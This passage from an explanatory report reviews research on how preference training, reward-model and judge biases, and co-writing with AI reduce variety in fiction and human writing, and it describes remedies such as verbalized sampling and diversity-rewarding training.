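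Correctness is only one part of merit, though. A clear, well-organised answer is probably more typical and more helpful than a muddled one, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for clarity. People also judge helpfulness differently from literary quality, and a novel can be good partly because it is hard to predict.

In the paper's second test, which used four datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52 to 62 percent of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. The first test's weakness is greater here, because the researchers did not match these pairs for merit. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one dataset, and the results were similar, so replacing human raters with a model may not remove the bias.

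Collecting more ratings would not remove raters' bias either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward model that predicts raters perfectly also predicts their bias. The same paper finds that supervised fine-tuning has no such built-in bias and can leave a model either more or less varied than its target.

Most of the variety that the Olmo 3 models lost in their stories disappeared during SFT, before any preference training. Zhang and colleagues' description of typicality bias as a fundamental cause of lost variety is therefore probably too strong for fiction. The bias could still have contributed indirectly, because other models wrote many of the SFT examples, and some of those models had already been through preference training.

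### When raters disagree

Most collections of ratings contain only a few opinions per answer, which makes it hard to tell a dull answer from a divisive one. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 opinions on each answer or pair of answers for 50 of their open-ended prompts. For each prompt, people rated 15 answers from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs, making 31,250 judgments in total. People often disagreed about which answer was better, as general readers also did when comparing short passages of fiction.

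The researchers then checked how well various automatic scores matched the average human preference. The table shows correlations for four example scorers out of about 66. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Scorer | All 500 pairs | The 325 most disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a judge of overall quality | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Nemotron 70B reward model | 0.16 | 0.04 |
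| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Predictability of the answer to Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.27 |

All four matched people's preferences less well on the pairs where people disagreed. Part of the drop comes from selecting pairs for disagreement. If 13 people prefer one answer and 12 the other, the average preference is close to zero and largely a matter of chance, so even an excellent scorer would struggle to match it. But on the same pairs, the judge's correlation fell by 87 percent and the predictability score's by only 37 percent, so the selection probably doesn't explain all of the judge's decline.

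The last row is also relevant to typicality bias. Scores based only on how predictable each answer was to 56 language models correlated with people's preferences at 0.31 to 0.46, more strongly than the scores from any of the four judges and most of the six reward models. If higher scores mean more predictable text, as the comparison implies, people preferred predictable answers even when the prompts were open-ended.

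Jiang and colleagues also found a poorer fit among answers that people liked about equally. They argue that reward models should give such answers similar scores but don't. Preference training magnifies small differences in reward, so if a reward model scores one of two equally popular endings slightly higher, that ending could become the standard one.

### The habits of reward models and judges

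Some of these errors are systematic. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features common in AI answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, a model rewrote one answer to each of 100 questions, strengthening that feature while changing as little else as possible. Three people compared each rewrite with the original, and the researchers took the majority view. Four reward models and three commercial models acting as judges compared the same pairs.

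The models disagreed with the human majority in 39 percent of comparisons on average. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85 percent of cases, while people chose it about half the time. The models chose the answer formatted as a list in about 90 percent of pairs, but the reward models did so about as often as people did.

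To see where these habits came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the data used to train the reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, human raters chose the one with jargon 54 percent of the time. This very slight preference may have had nothing to do with the jargon, since experts may use more technical terms and also give better answers. A reward model can't easily separate the two effects, and may learn to reward the jargon itself.

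These tests show that a company can train a model towards something its own raters would reject. They used only factual questions and questions that stated an opinion, so they don't show that reward models favour vague novels. Retraining the reward models on examples that penalised the five features reduced the average disagreement from 39 to 33 percent.

Training that makes a model write predictable fiction may also teach it to prefer predictable fiction when it acts as a judge. Such a judge would give lower scores to a model that learned to write more originally. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, each with about 7 billion parameters. Every version from the base model onwards wrote very short stories for ten prompts, then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

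Training made the models' stories more predictable, as expected. Surprise per token, measured with the other family's base model, was 7 to 9 percent lower for the trained OLMo-2 models and 24 to 25 percent lower for the Zephyr ones. Training hardly changed how the models judged stories. When they were asked which story was better, no trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable one rose by even one percentage point, though with only ten prompts, the true increase could be as large as 2.7 points for a typical pair.

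Training did damage the judges in other ways. They became more sensitive to the length of the stories and the order in which they appeared. When asked which story was more *creative*, trained judges could no longer reliably tell a story from the same words in random order. One chose the scrambled version 87 percent of the time. A company that used such a model to reward creativity could end up rewarding incoherent text.

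This result applies to two families of small models and may not hold for the much larger models that companies now use. It also doesn't contradict the evidence on human raters. If raters favour familiar text, a reward model trained on their choices can learn that bias, whether or not ordinary post-training would have produced it.

### Do models notice what readers notice?

Paid raters follow instructions, which may make them agree more than ordinary readers would. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, avoided this by using 2,523 sets of highlights that people had made on 120 web documents for their own purposes, using a social highlighting platform. They asked 18 models from 11 companies to rank the sentences in each document by importance, and kept the top fifth.

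The median document had 70 sentences, of which each reader and each model contributed 14. Two readers had about 4.1 of these in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7. Much of this overlap arises because both readers and models favour sentences of certain lengths in certain positions. After subtracting the overlap expected from length and position, the readers shared 0.6 sentences and the models 2.8.

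Those two models were an unusually similar pair. Expressed as a share of the sentences chosen, the extra agreement was 0.203 for them, 0.093 for the median pair of models and 0.040 for two readers. Pairs of small models agreed no more than readers did. Newer models agreed more, both with each other and with readers:

| Extra agreement | 2024 models | 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| With each other | 0.056 | 0.178 |
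| With readers | 0.013 | 0.037 |

The 2026 models agree with a reader about as much as another reader does. But the models mostly differ from readers in the same direction, while readers differ from one another in many directions. The newer models in the study were also more often large commercial ones, so the trend may be due to size as much as to release date.

Two features of the design make the gap between the models' agreement and the readers' look larger than it is. The researchers used each model's top choices but had to pick at random from the highlights of readers who had marked too many sentences. When they treated the models the same way, the agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.203 to 0.122, still three times the readers' level. All the models also had the same instruction, while the readers had none. Asking a model to predict what readers would highlight, rather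 than to choose what was important, changed its choices considerably.

This is indirect evidence about taste, because choosing important sentences is different from judging prose. Still, it suggests that a panel of judge models from different companies may not replace a panel of readers, since averaging the models' scores would not remove any preferences they share. Similarly, in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025), models labelling texts agreed more with each other than with human coders.

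### Pizza, sushi and Christmas

A model's defaults can also favour one culture's taste over another's. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment in which 60 people in India and 58 in the United States wrote four short texts in English. Three were about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth asked their boss for two weeks' leave. About half the participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

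The model's most common food suggestions included pizza and sushi, and its most common festival was Christmas, though the researchers had not told it to be American. Indian participants accepted 25 percent of suggestions in a typical task, compared with 19 percent for Americans. AI supplied about 53 percent of the Indians' text and 42 percent of the Americans'. Indians also changed suggestions in slightly more of their tasks, and each suggestion they accepted sped up their writing less.

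Agarwal and colleagues found that AI writing suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans. The suggestions affected style as well as subject matter, and some participants described their own food and festivals as a Western visitor might. American participants had less to change, since the suggestions already suited them.

The experiment was small, with only 24 Indians in the group that wrote without AI. The Indian participants worked on an English-language website and may have known American culture better than most Indians, which would tend to make the effect smaller. In a preliminary check, the model switched to Indian suggestions when the text already mentioned something Indian. It could therefore write for Indian readers, but only with a cue that it didn't require for American readers.

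A model with different defaults would push writers in a different direction. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write emails to a boss in their own language. Each wrote one without help, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. Participants shifted towards the style of the draft they were given. Japanese participants shifted most with the direct draft, and Americans with the apologetic one.

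The researchers had picked drafts that differed as much as possible, so everyday drafts would probably have smaller effects. While preparing the drafts, they also found that directness varied by company. GPT-5.5 wrote the most direct drafts in both languages, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were more indirect. All three became more indirect when the prompt was in Japanese, so a model's default directness also depends on the language of the request.

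### What the companies write down

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its February 2025 version, asks for clear, direct writing in a suitably professional tone, warns against flattery and encourages creativity. By default, it rules out erotica and extreme gore, except in creative and other contexts where they are appropriate.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on general values and judgment than on detailed rules. Much more of it is about honesty, safety and character than about prose. One of its aims is for Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity, which is close to the concern about concentration of content, but a written aim is not evidence that training achieves it.

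Both documents leave plots, images and endings almost entirely to training and to the user's request. Neither instructs a model to compare time to a river, for example, or to call a character Elias. System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, mostly cover abilities and safety tests. The companies' instructions to raters and prompts for judge models would reveal more about literary taste, but outsiders rarely see these for the leading commercial models.

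Written rules most clearly affect what a model refuses to write. ChatGPT's limits on explicit material, for example, left room for specialised erotica services. A company chooses such rules and can change them.

### Is it the company's taste?

If each company trained its own taste into its models, models from the same company should agree with each other more than with a rival's models. Nakayashiki and Watanabe's data show little sign of this. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a median extra agreement of 0.204 on which sentences were important, almost the same as the 0.203 between GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Two of Google's Gemini models agreed more than any other pair, at 0.289, but a Gemini and a Claude model reached 0.259.

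There is more evidence of a house style in prose. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that training made each family's stories more familiar to its own trained model. Some of this was a general chatbot style that was also familiar to the other family's trained model. After they subtracted that part, about two thirds of the change remained for OLMo-2 and a little under half for Zephyr. So each family had its own style on top of a shared one, though it may not be a style that anybody at the company chose or likes.

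In Chakrabarty and colleagues' tests, trained writers and general readers disagreed about prompted AI prose, so a company that hired trained writers as raters would reward different prose from one that hired general readers. Either choice would be a judgment of taste, even if the company made it only to save money.

Refusals and explicit rules about tone therefore reflect a company's taste. There is less evidence that companies intend the plots, images and endings their models produce. Those mostly look like common habits in the training text, which raters and the models that replace them then reinforce. The company is still responsible for them, since it picks the data and the raters and decides whether to correct the result. But because rival companies use similar text and similar judgments, readers could get much the same fiction from all of them even if no company wanted that.

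## Do people who write with AI become more alike?

In Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample of self-published fiction, about 60 percent of the books with any AI text were no more than half AI-written. Their writers had ideas of their own and could decide how far to follow the model's habits. People using AI could therefore write more varied stories as a group than the model would alone, or they could drift towards its usual choices.

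Suppose four people write a ghost story, a heist, a war story and a romance, and readers rate each one 5 out of 10. An AI model then suggests the same plot about a lighthouse to all four. Three of them use it and score 6, which raises the average rating to 5.75. Each of those three writers gained by accepting the suggestion, and someone who reads only one of the stories will probably get a better one than before. But the four stories now have only two plots between them, and half of the possible pairs share a plot, so anyone who reads all four will read the lighthouse plot three times.

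### The studies that set the question

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found that AI ideas made very short stories more creative individually but more alike as a group. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone, a third could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help. Stories by people who could get five ideas scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty than stories by people who worked alone, and 9.0 percent higher for usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable they were. Writers who had done badly on a separate creativity test gained the most, and those who had done best gained almost nothing.

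To measure variety, the researchers compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. On a scale up to 100, average similarity was 90.0 for people working alone. It was 0.9 points higher with one AI idea and 0.7 points higher with up to five. These increases are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among people working alone.

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 writers to write 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with suggestions from the base model GPT-3, and one with suggestions from InstructGPT, which OpenAI had post-trained on human feedback. Each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays it was used for.

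Only InstructGPT made different people's essays more alike. The researchers reduced each essay to a list of key points and measured how much wording the lists shared. The scores were 0.154 for people working alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Text length can distort such comparisons, but it probably doesn't explain the difference between the two models, because the essays written with them were about equally long. The added similarity came mainly from InstructGPT's text, while the parts people typed themselves stayed as varied as before.

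Both effects were small, and much stronger models have since replaced all three. But later studies have mostly found effects in the same direction. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reviewed 28 studies with 8,214 participants and estimated that working with AI lowers the diversity of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations. If diversity scores follow a bell curve, the average score with AI would be lower than about 80 percent of scores without it.

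Not every study finds that AI makes people's work more alike. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, showed more than 800 people ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants before asking for an idea of their own. People who saw many AI ideas produced a more diverse set of ideas, though their individual ideas were no more creative. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment with AI ideas written from the viewpoints of different invented characters. Its 97 stories showed no significant change in similarity. The sample was too small to show that variety had increased, but the margin of error rules out an increase in similarity as large as the one Doshi and Hauser found.

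### Ideas or polish?

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) separated AI help with ideas from AI help with wording. They asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors and explain them. Some worked alone, some received AI suggestions for both the metaphor and the explanation, and others wrote their own metaphor and used AI only for the explanation.

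Dong and Yakura measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others. Without AI, the similarity was about 0.41. Using AI for ideas raised it by 0.036, while using AI only for explanations made no clear difference. But when they measured the metaphors and explanations together, AI help with the explanations raised similarity by 0.046. People who used AI only for the explanations kept their own ideas but expressed them in more similar ways.

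Non-native speakers working alone wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers. With AI ideas, the difference was too small to detect, although the study could not reliably show that it had shrunk. This is consistent with the experiment in which AI suggestions moved Indian writers towards Western styles. People whose habits differ most from a model's defaults may lose the most variety when they write with AI.

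However, ideas from AI don't always make people's answers more alike. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which people proposed creative explanations for odd events, such as stars disappearing from the night sky. Three judges sorted batches of 20 answers into groups that expressed much the same idea. The batches averaged 7.5 groups when people worked alone, 1.8 when the answers were copied from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and 7.7 when GPT-5.4 supplied a few ideas and people wrote the answers.

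The form of the ideas may explain why this result differs from Dong and Yakura's. GPT-5.4 offered several phrases of three to five words, which people still had to turn into an explanation. In the metaphor experiment, the AI's suggestion was already a complete answer. Nobody has tested this by giving people the same idea at different lengths. The judges also saw answers to only two questions.

### One person in a chain of AI models

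Some publishers may automate most of the writing and keep people for one task. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested which task preserves the most variety when people do it. Each short story went through six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo did each step. The study included 333 writers and 427 story versions. A separate group rated the stories for creativity from 1 to 7.

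The researchers measured variety as the average embedding distance between stories written from the same prompt.

| Who did the work | Variety |
|---|---|
| People at every step | 0.53 |
| AI, with people revising | 0.40 |
| AI, with a person planning | 0.36 |
| AI, with a person drafting | 0.28 |
| AI, with people reviewing | 0.21 |
| AI at every step | 0.19 |

Stories written entirely by AI scored 5.10 for creativity, and those written entirely by people scored 4.35. When people planned the stories, about half of the variety missing from the all-AI stories returned, and creativity stayed close to the all-AI level. When people revised the stories, somewhat more variety returned, but average creativity was 4.54, the lowest of the groups that mixed human and AI work. The creativity differences among the mixed groups could be due to chance. Planning and revising are also hard to compare because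 each chain had one human plan but two human revisions.

A human draft helped less, partly because it followed an AI plan and partly because later AI revisions removed some of its variety. Human reviewers made almost no difference. So an author who only comments on AI drafts may feel involved without making the books less alike.

According to an AI model's labels, people more often removed or transformed parts of the story when revising, while GPT-4 Turbo mostly reworded and expanded what was there. Two separate AI chains produced stories with a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for a lost daughter.

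GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and the team ran it at a temperature of 0.5, which tends to make answers more alike than the default of 1. The researchers also discarded 40 of the 467 stories they collected from human participants, some of them because several people had submitted much the same off-topic story about a dragon and a world without pain.

### The loss speeds up as more people use AI

Nguyen and colleagues also studied what happens when only some people use AI. Their main experiments used the open model Qwen3-235B for two tasks, explaining odd events and writing stories of three to five sentences. Each task had four prompts, and they collected about 50 answers to each prompt under each way of dividing the work. They then mixed answers written with and without AI to represent different rates of adoption.

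Variety here means how different two randomly chosen answers are on average, according to their embeddings. If a share *x* of people use AI, both answers come from AI users with probability *x*², neither does with probability (1 − *x*)², and one does with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). The variety of the whole collection is therefore

*D*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)² *D*(human) + *x*² *D*(AI) + 2*x*(1 − *x*) *D*(between),

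where *D*(between) is the average difference between an answer written without AI and one written with it.

In the extreme case, AI users simply copy the model's answer. If human variety is set at 1, the variety of copied answers is 0.33, based on what Nguyen and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4. If a copied answer also differs from a human one as much as two human answers differ from each other, then variety when a share *x* of people copy is *D*(*x*) = 1 − 0.67*x*². Variety falls by 17 percent when half the people copy and by 67 percent when everybody does, so the second half of adopters reduces it three times as much as the first. A market where AI use is still spreading could therefore look almost as varied as ever shortly before it narrows sharply.

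The estimate for half adoption agrees with what happened when people could choose whether to use AI. Half of the participants accepted a ready-made answer from GPT-5.4 when offered one, and the collection of answers was 16 percent less varied than without AI. Participants had a reason to accept, since the average quality of the collection was 24 percent higher and people spent 40 percent less time on their answers.

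In the main experiments, variety fell less when people edited the AI's draft or had the AI finish theirs than when they copied the AI. The work covered only one round of writing, so it doesn't show whether people who read each other's AI-assisted stories grow more alike over time. The formula also leaves out competition, which gives novelists a reason to avoid plots their rivals are using.

### Essays can become alike in one respect and not in another

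In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) compared 6,875 essays on car-free cities or the American electoral college. They started with 1,375 essays by students, had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rewrite each one in three ways, and had it write another 1,375 from scratch. GPT-5 then scored every essay on five structural features and overall quality.

GPT-5 gave the students' original essays an average quality score of 2.7 out of 6, and the rewritten essays averaged between 4.2 and 4.7. The table shows how much the spread of scores, measured as variance, changed from the originals.

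| Feature | "Please improve" | Specific advice on structure | "Rewrite in your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical connections | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of perspectives | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The essays became more alike in how logically they connected ideas, mostly because the weak ones improved. After the "please improve" request, the weakest third rose from 2.1 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and the strongest third from 3.5 to 4.1. Few readers would miss the disjointed essays. The loss of variety in structure is more worrying, because the most original essays became more conventional, with their average originality score falling from 2.9 to 2.1.

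The spread of scores is a poor measure of whether essays share ideas, though, because scores would vary widely even if every student made the same argument with a different level of skill. No students used AI in this study either, so nobody had the chance to reject a change. The results do show that a detailed request can have the opposite effect to a vague one, at least on the depth of the essays' arguments.

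### Do the habits last without the AI?

All these experiments measured text that people wrote with AI available or that AI had rewritten, so they don't show whether the writers themselves changed. A lasting change would also affect what they write without AI. If they go back to their old habits when they write alone, the similarity should disappear.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 college students through a week of creative tasks. A control group worked without AI throughout. The other students used ChatGPT for five days and were more creative on each of them. When they worked without ChatGPT on the seventh day, their performance returned to its earlier level, and it was no better on the thirtieth. But their ideas remained more alike.

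This is the most direct evidence that AI can narrow what people later write alone, but it comes from very few people. The students might also have remembered and reused similar ChatGPT answers they had seen, without a broader change in how they thought. Padmakumar and He found no such effect in the text people typed themselves, although their writers used the models for minutes rather than days.

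People can pick up a chatbot's words after a much shorter exposure. In an experiment reported in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly told to prefer one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

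People also pick up words from each other this way, and the researchers report a similar-sized effect in studies of human conversation. But a popular chatbot can repeat the same preference to millions of people, rather than the few that one person influences. The experiment lasted only one session, so it can't show how long people kept using the new words.

### "Delve" in podcasts

Published writing outside the laboratory has changed as well. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, describes work by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues on 880,000 texts. They found that AI made writing more uniform but left its core content the same. But spontaneous speech is better evidence of whether people themselves have changed, because the author of a written text may have pasted in a paragraph from ChatGPT.

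Yakura and colleagues transcribed 824,634 podcast episodes, dated up to April 2026, that a classifier had identified as unscripted. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they estimated how often people would have said it without ChatGPT, by combining other words whose use had followed a similar pattern before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44 percent more common in science and technology podcasts than this estimate. Of the 36 words that early GPT models favoured most strongly, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

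Use of "delve" then fell as people began to treat it as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI's newer models used it less. By the most recent months, it was 15 percent less common than expected in science and technology podcasts and 35 percent less common in a general sample. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed more common than expected. People can evidently reject an AI habit they recognise, though this is much easier with a well-known word than with a familiar plot.

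*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), a smaller study, found a weaker change. It compared about 22 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Twenty words associated with AI became roughly 23 percent more common on average, compared with 3 percent for their synonyms. Only five of the 20 rose significantly, while "crucial" and "realm" fell significantly. The study leaves open whether AI caused the overall increase.

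Neither study shows that speech has become less varied. Someone who starts saying "delve" as well as "explore" has a larger active vocabulary. Yakura and colleagues also found no corresponding drop in the use of words that ChatGPT tends to avoid. The podcasts show that AI can change how people speak, but to measure concentration, researchers would have to compare how similar the speakers are to one another.

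### When AI text trains the next model

Padmakumar and He warn of a feedback loop in which models learn from text that earlier models helped to write, then reproduce its patterns more strongly. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality or variety *model collapse*. Inoshita and colleagues cite an experiment by Yanzhu Guo and colleagues in which repeated training on AI-written text steadily reduced the variety of a model's output.

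Collapse depends on what else is in the training data. Suppose a plot appears in 10 percent of human books, and each model writes it half as often as it appears in that model's training text. The table shows the plot's share of the training text under three policies.

| Training text for each new model | Share after nine rounds |
|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 0.02% |
| All earlier text, plus an equal batch from the latest model | 3.5% and still falling |
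| Half new human text, half the previous model's output | 6.7% and stable |

With the first policy, the share halves every time. Keeping the old text slows the loss, but the original human books become a smaller and smaller part of the collection. A constant supply of human text stops the decline. If *h* is the human share of each training set, *r* is how often people use the plot, and *k* is the model's rate of use relative to its training text, the plot's share settles at

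*hr* / (1 − (1 − *h*)*k*).

Even with only 10 percent human text, the plot would settle at 1.8 percent and not disappear.

A model with no bias against a rare plot can also lose it by chance. If 2 in 1,000 books use the plot, and the next model trains on 1,000 new books with the same chance of using it, there is a 13.5 percent chance that none of them does and the new model has no example to learn from. With 100,000 books, the chance is practically zero, so this matters mainly for very rare material or small training sets.

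Real training differs from all three policies because people choose which AI texts to publish and often edit them first. If they mostly discard the clichés, *k* rises and the loss slows, but it speeds up if they publish the most typical results. Outsiders can't estimate *h* or *k* for the leading commercial models because the providers disclose too little about their data.

Human text protects variety only if people keep writing differently from the models, and podcast results from Yakura and colleagues suggest that people are picking up some of the models' habits. In the example, if human authors also started using the plot half as often, its stable share would fall from 6.7 to 3.3 percent. So far, the evidence that people are changing concerns individual words much more than plots. Providers can keep training on books from before ChatGPT, which are free of its influence, but those books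 contain nothing that people have thought of since.

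## What can restore variety, and at what cost?

The easiest remedy is to write a better request, because anybody can do it without waiting for a company to retrain its model. A better request can make a model's stories less alike, which reduces concentration of content. It doesn't reduce concentration of source, because the stories still come from the same model.

### Asking for something less usual

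Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, using the same 15 models and 12 topics as in their main test. One rewording added the word "creative". Another told the model to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and then do something different. The most effective told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery.

They measured variety partly by effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers' embeddings differ. The poet prompt raised it from 17 to 29 for a typical model and from 44 to 120 for all the models together. Longer answers can't explain the gain, because this prompt produced the shortest ones.

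The gain in ideas was much smaller. Among the answers that an AI model could classify by main idea, the two strongest rewordings lowered the most common idea's share from 48 to about 35 percent. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The share of answers the sorting model could not classify roughly doubled, from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent. Some of these may have been fresh images and others nonsense, but Schaeffer and colleagues did not test quality.

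If everybody asks for something unusual, they may all get the same unusual thing. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it chose 42 in 78 percent of attempts. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52 percent.

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of lost variety, also proposed a way around it called verbalized sampling. The user asks for several answers with their probabilities, then leaves the choice to chance. For a metaphor about time, it could work like this:

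1. The user writes, "Give five different metaphors about time, with the probability of each."
2. The model lists a river at 40 percent, a thief at 20, a weaver at 15, a sculptor at 15 and a candle at 10.
3. The user, or a program, draws one of the five at random according to those percentages.

If a model asked for one metaphor uses the river 85 percent of the time, two users will get the same image at least 72 percent of the time. If both draw at random from the list above, the figure is about 26 percent. The randomness matters because users who pick their favourite may all choose the river.

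Jang and colleagues' experiments help explain why a list can work when a single request fails. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time. In 200 separate attempts it always answered A, but it gave the right percentages when asked to describe the distribution. Raising the temperature would not have solved the problem, because on some of their tasks the top answer was more than a million times as probable as the next one. Getting a 70–30 split from those odds would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's maximum is 2.

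A second test, on 100 questions from American opinion surveys, is more informative because the model could not simply repeat percentages from the prompt. When GPT-4o played 100 respondents one at a time, 46 percent of its answers would have had to change to match the real results, compared with 22 percent when it estimated the full distribution of answers at once.

No survey can show how often a metaphor about time should involve a thief, so nobody can check the percentages in the example. Generating the list also takes more computation than generating a single answer. For a novel, it would make sense to ask for ten premises, draw one at random and have the model write only that book. This might preserve a good deal of variety, since plans made a large difference in Li and colleagues' chains of human and AI writers. But their plans came from people, and a model's ten premises may be very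 similar.

### Can a prompt undo what training did?

Karouzos and colleagues concluded from their Olmo 3 study that changes at inference, when people use the finished model, cannot fix diversity collapse on their own. The original version of *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion, which Schaeffer and colleagues dispute. Jiang and colleagues had based it on a test of the min-p method, which left answers much alike. But a reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's developers found no gain in variety from the method. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about other methods, such as rewording the prompt.

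The Olmo 3 study and the prompting test mostly measure different things. Karouzos and colleagues compared trained models with their base model. Schaeffer and colleagues compared trained models under one prompt with the same models under another. Rewording a prompt could therefore increase variety and still leave most of the variety lost in training unrecovered. The findings would conflict only if the prompting test showed that prompts could close the whole gap, and it doesn't show that. Giving the reworded prompts to both the base and trained versions of Olmo 3 would show how much of the gap they close.

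### Rewarding rare answers

Providers can change the model itself, so that users get more variety without asking for it. For example, if raters give familiar answers a bonus during preference training, the provider can estimate that bonus and subtract it from the reward. In the earlier example, an exact correction would keep the original shares of 50 percent for the river, 30 for the thief and 20 for the weaver. Subtracting more than the bonus would make the shares more even. If it reduced the exponent in the formula to one half, they would become 42, 32 and 26 percent.

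Giving rare answers more weight can lower quality, because nonsense is rare too. With an exponent of one half, an answer with a probability of one in a million gets a weight of one in a thousand, and there are a great many possible nonsensical answers. The training therefore also needs a quality score that reliably rejects them. Judge models may not provide one, since they sometimes prefer scrambled stories.

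Another approach compares a model's answers with each other. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes one method, GAPO, by Oron Anschel and colleagues. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer loses reward according to the share of the group that gives the same answer. If eight of ten metaphors use a river, each loses 0.8, while the only one that uses a thief loses 0.1. This pushes the model towards giving every answer equally often. That may suit a request to name a tree, but some endings suit a story better than others and should probably appear more often.

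### Matching a spread of human answers

Supervised fine-tuning can instead teach a model to vary as much as people do. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt match. It proves that the model's chance differs from the human one by at most √*D*, where *D* is the model's average loss on the human answers minus the lowest loss any model could achieve. If two people's answers match 20 percent of the time and *D* is 0.01, the model's answers match between 10 and 30 percent of the time.

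The guarantee is much weaker for long texts, because *D* adds up over every token. An excess loss of 0.001 per token comes to 1 over a 1,000-token story. The guarantee then permits a difference of 100 percentage points, so it rules nothing out.

In the experiments, four small models learned from people's answers to three large surveys. Before this training, three of the four gave repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough examples, all four came close to the human rate. The same method worked on computer programs, where some models had started out more varied than people and others less.

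A provider that wanted the same result for fiction would need a large and varied collection of human stories, rather than examples from a few other models. Fine-tuning on a single author's books can produce prose that readers like, but it adds variety to the market only if different people choose different authors. Even then, all those versions could be built on one company's model.

### Training a model to do what it says

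Arabi and colleagues trained a model to sample from a distribution stated in the prompt. Their method gives each answer a separate reward,

reward = 2 × (target share − share among the other answers).

Suppose the target is 40 percent rivers, 30 percent thieves and 30 percent weavers, and a group of 11 answers contains nine rivers, one thief and one weaver. For each river, eight of the other ten answers are also rivers, so its reward is 2 × (0.4 − 0.8) = −0.8. The thief and the weaver have no matches among the other answers, so each gets 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6. Training makes rivers less common until the shares are close to the target. Giving the whole group a single score would not work, because this kind of reinforcement learning compares each answer's score with the group's average, and the two would always be equal.

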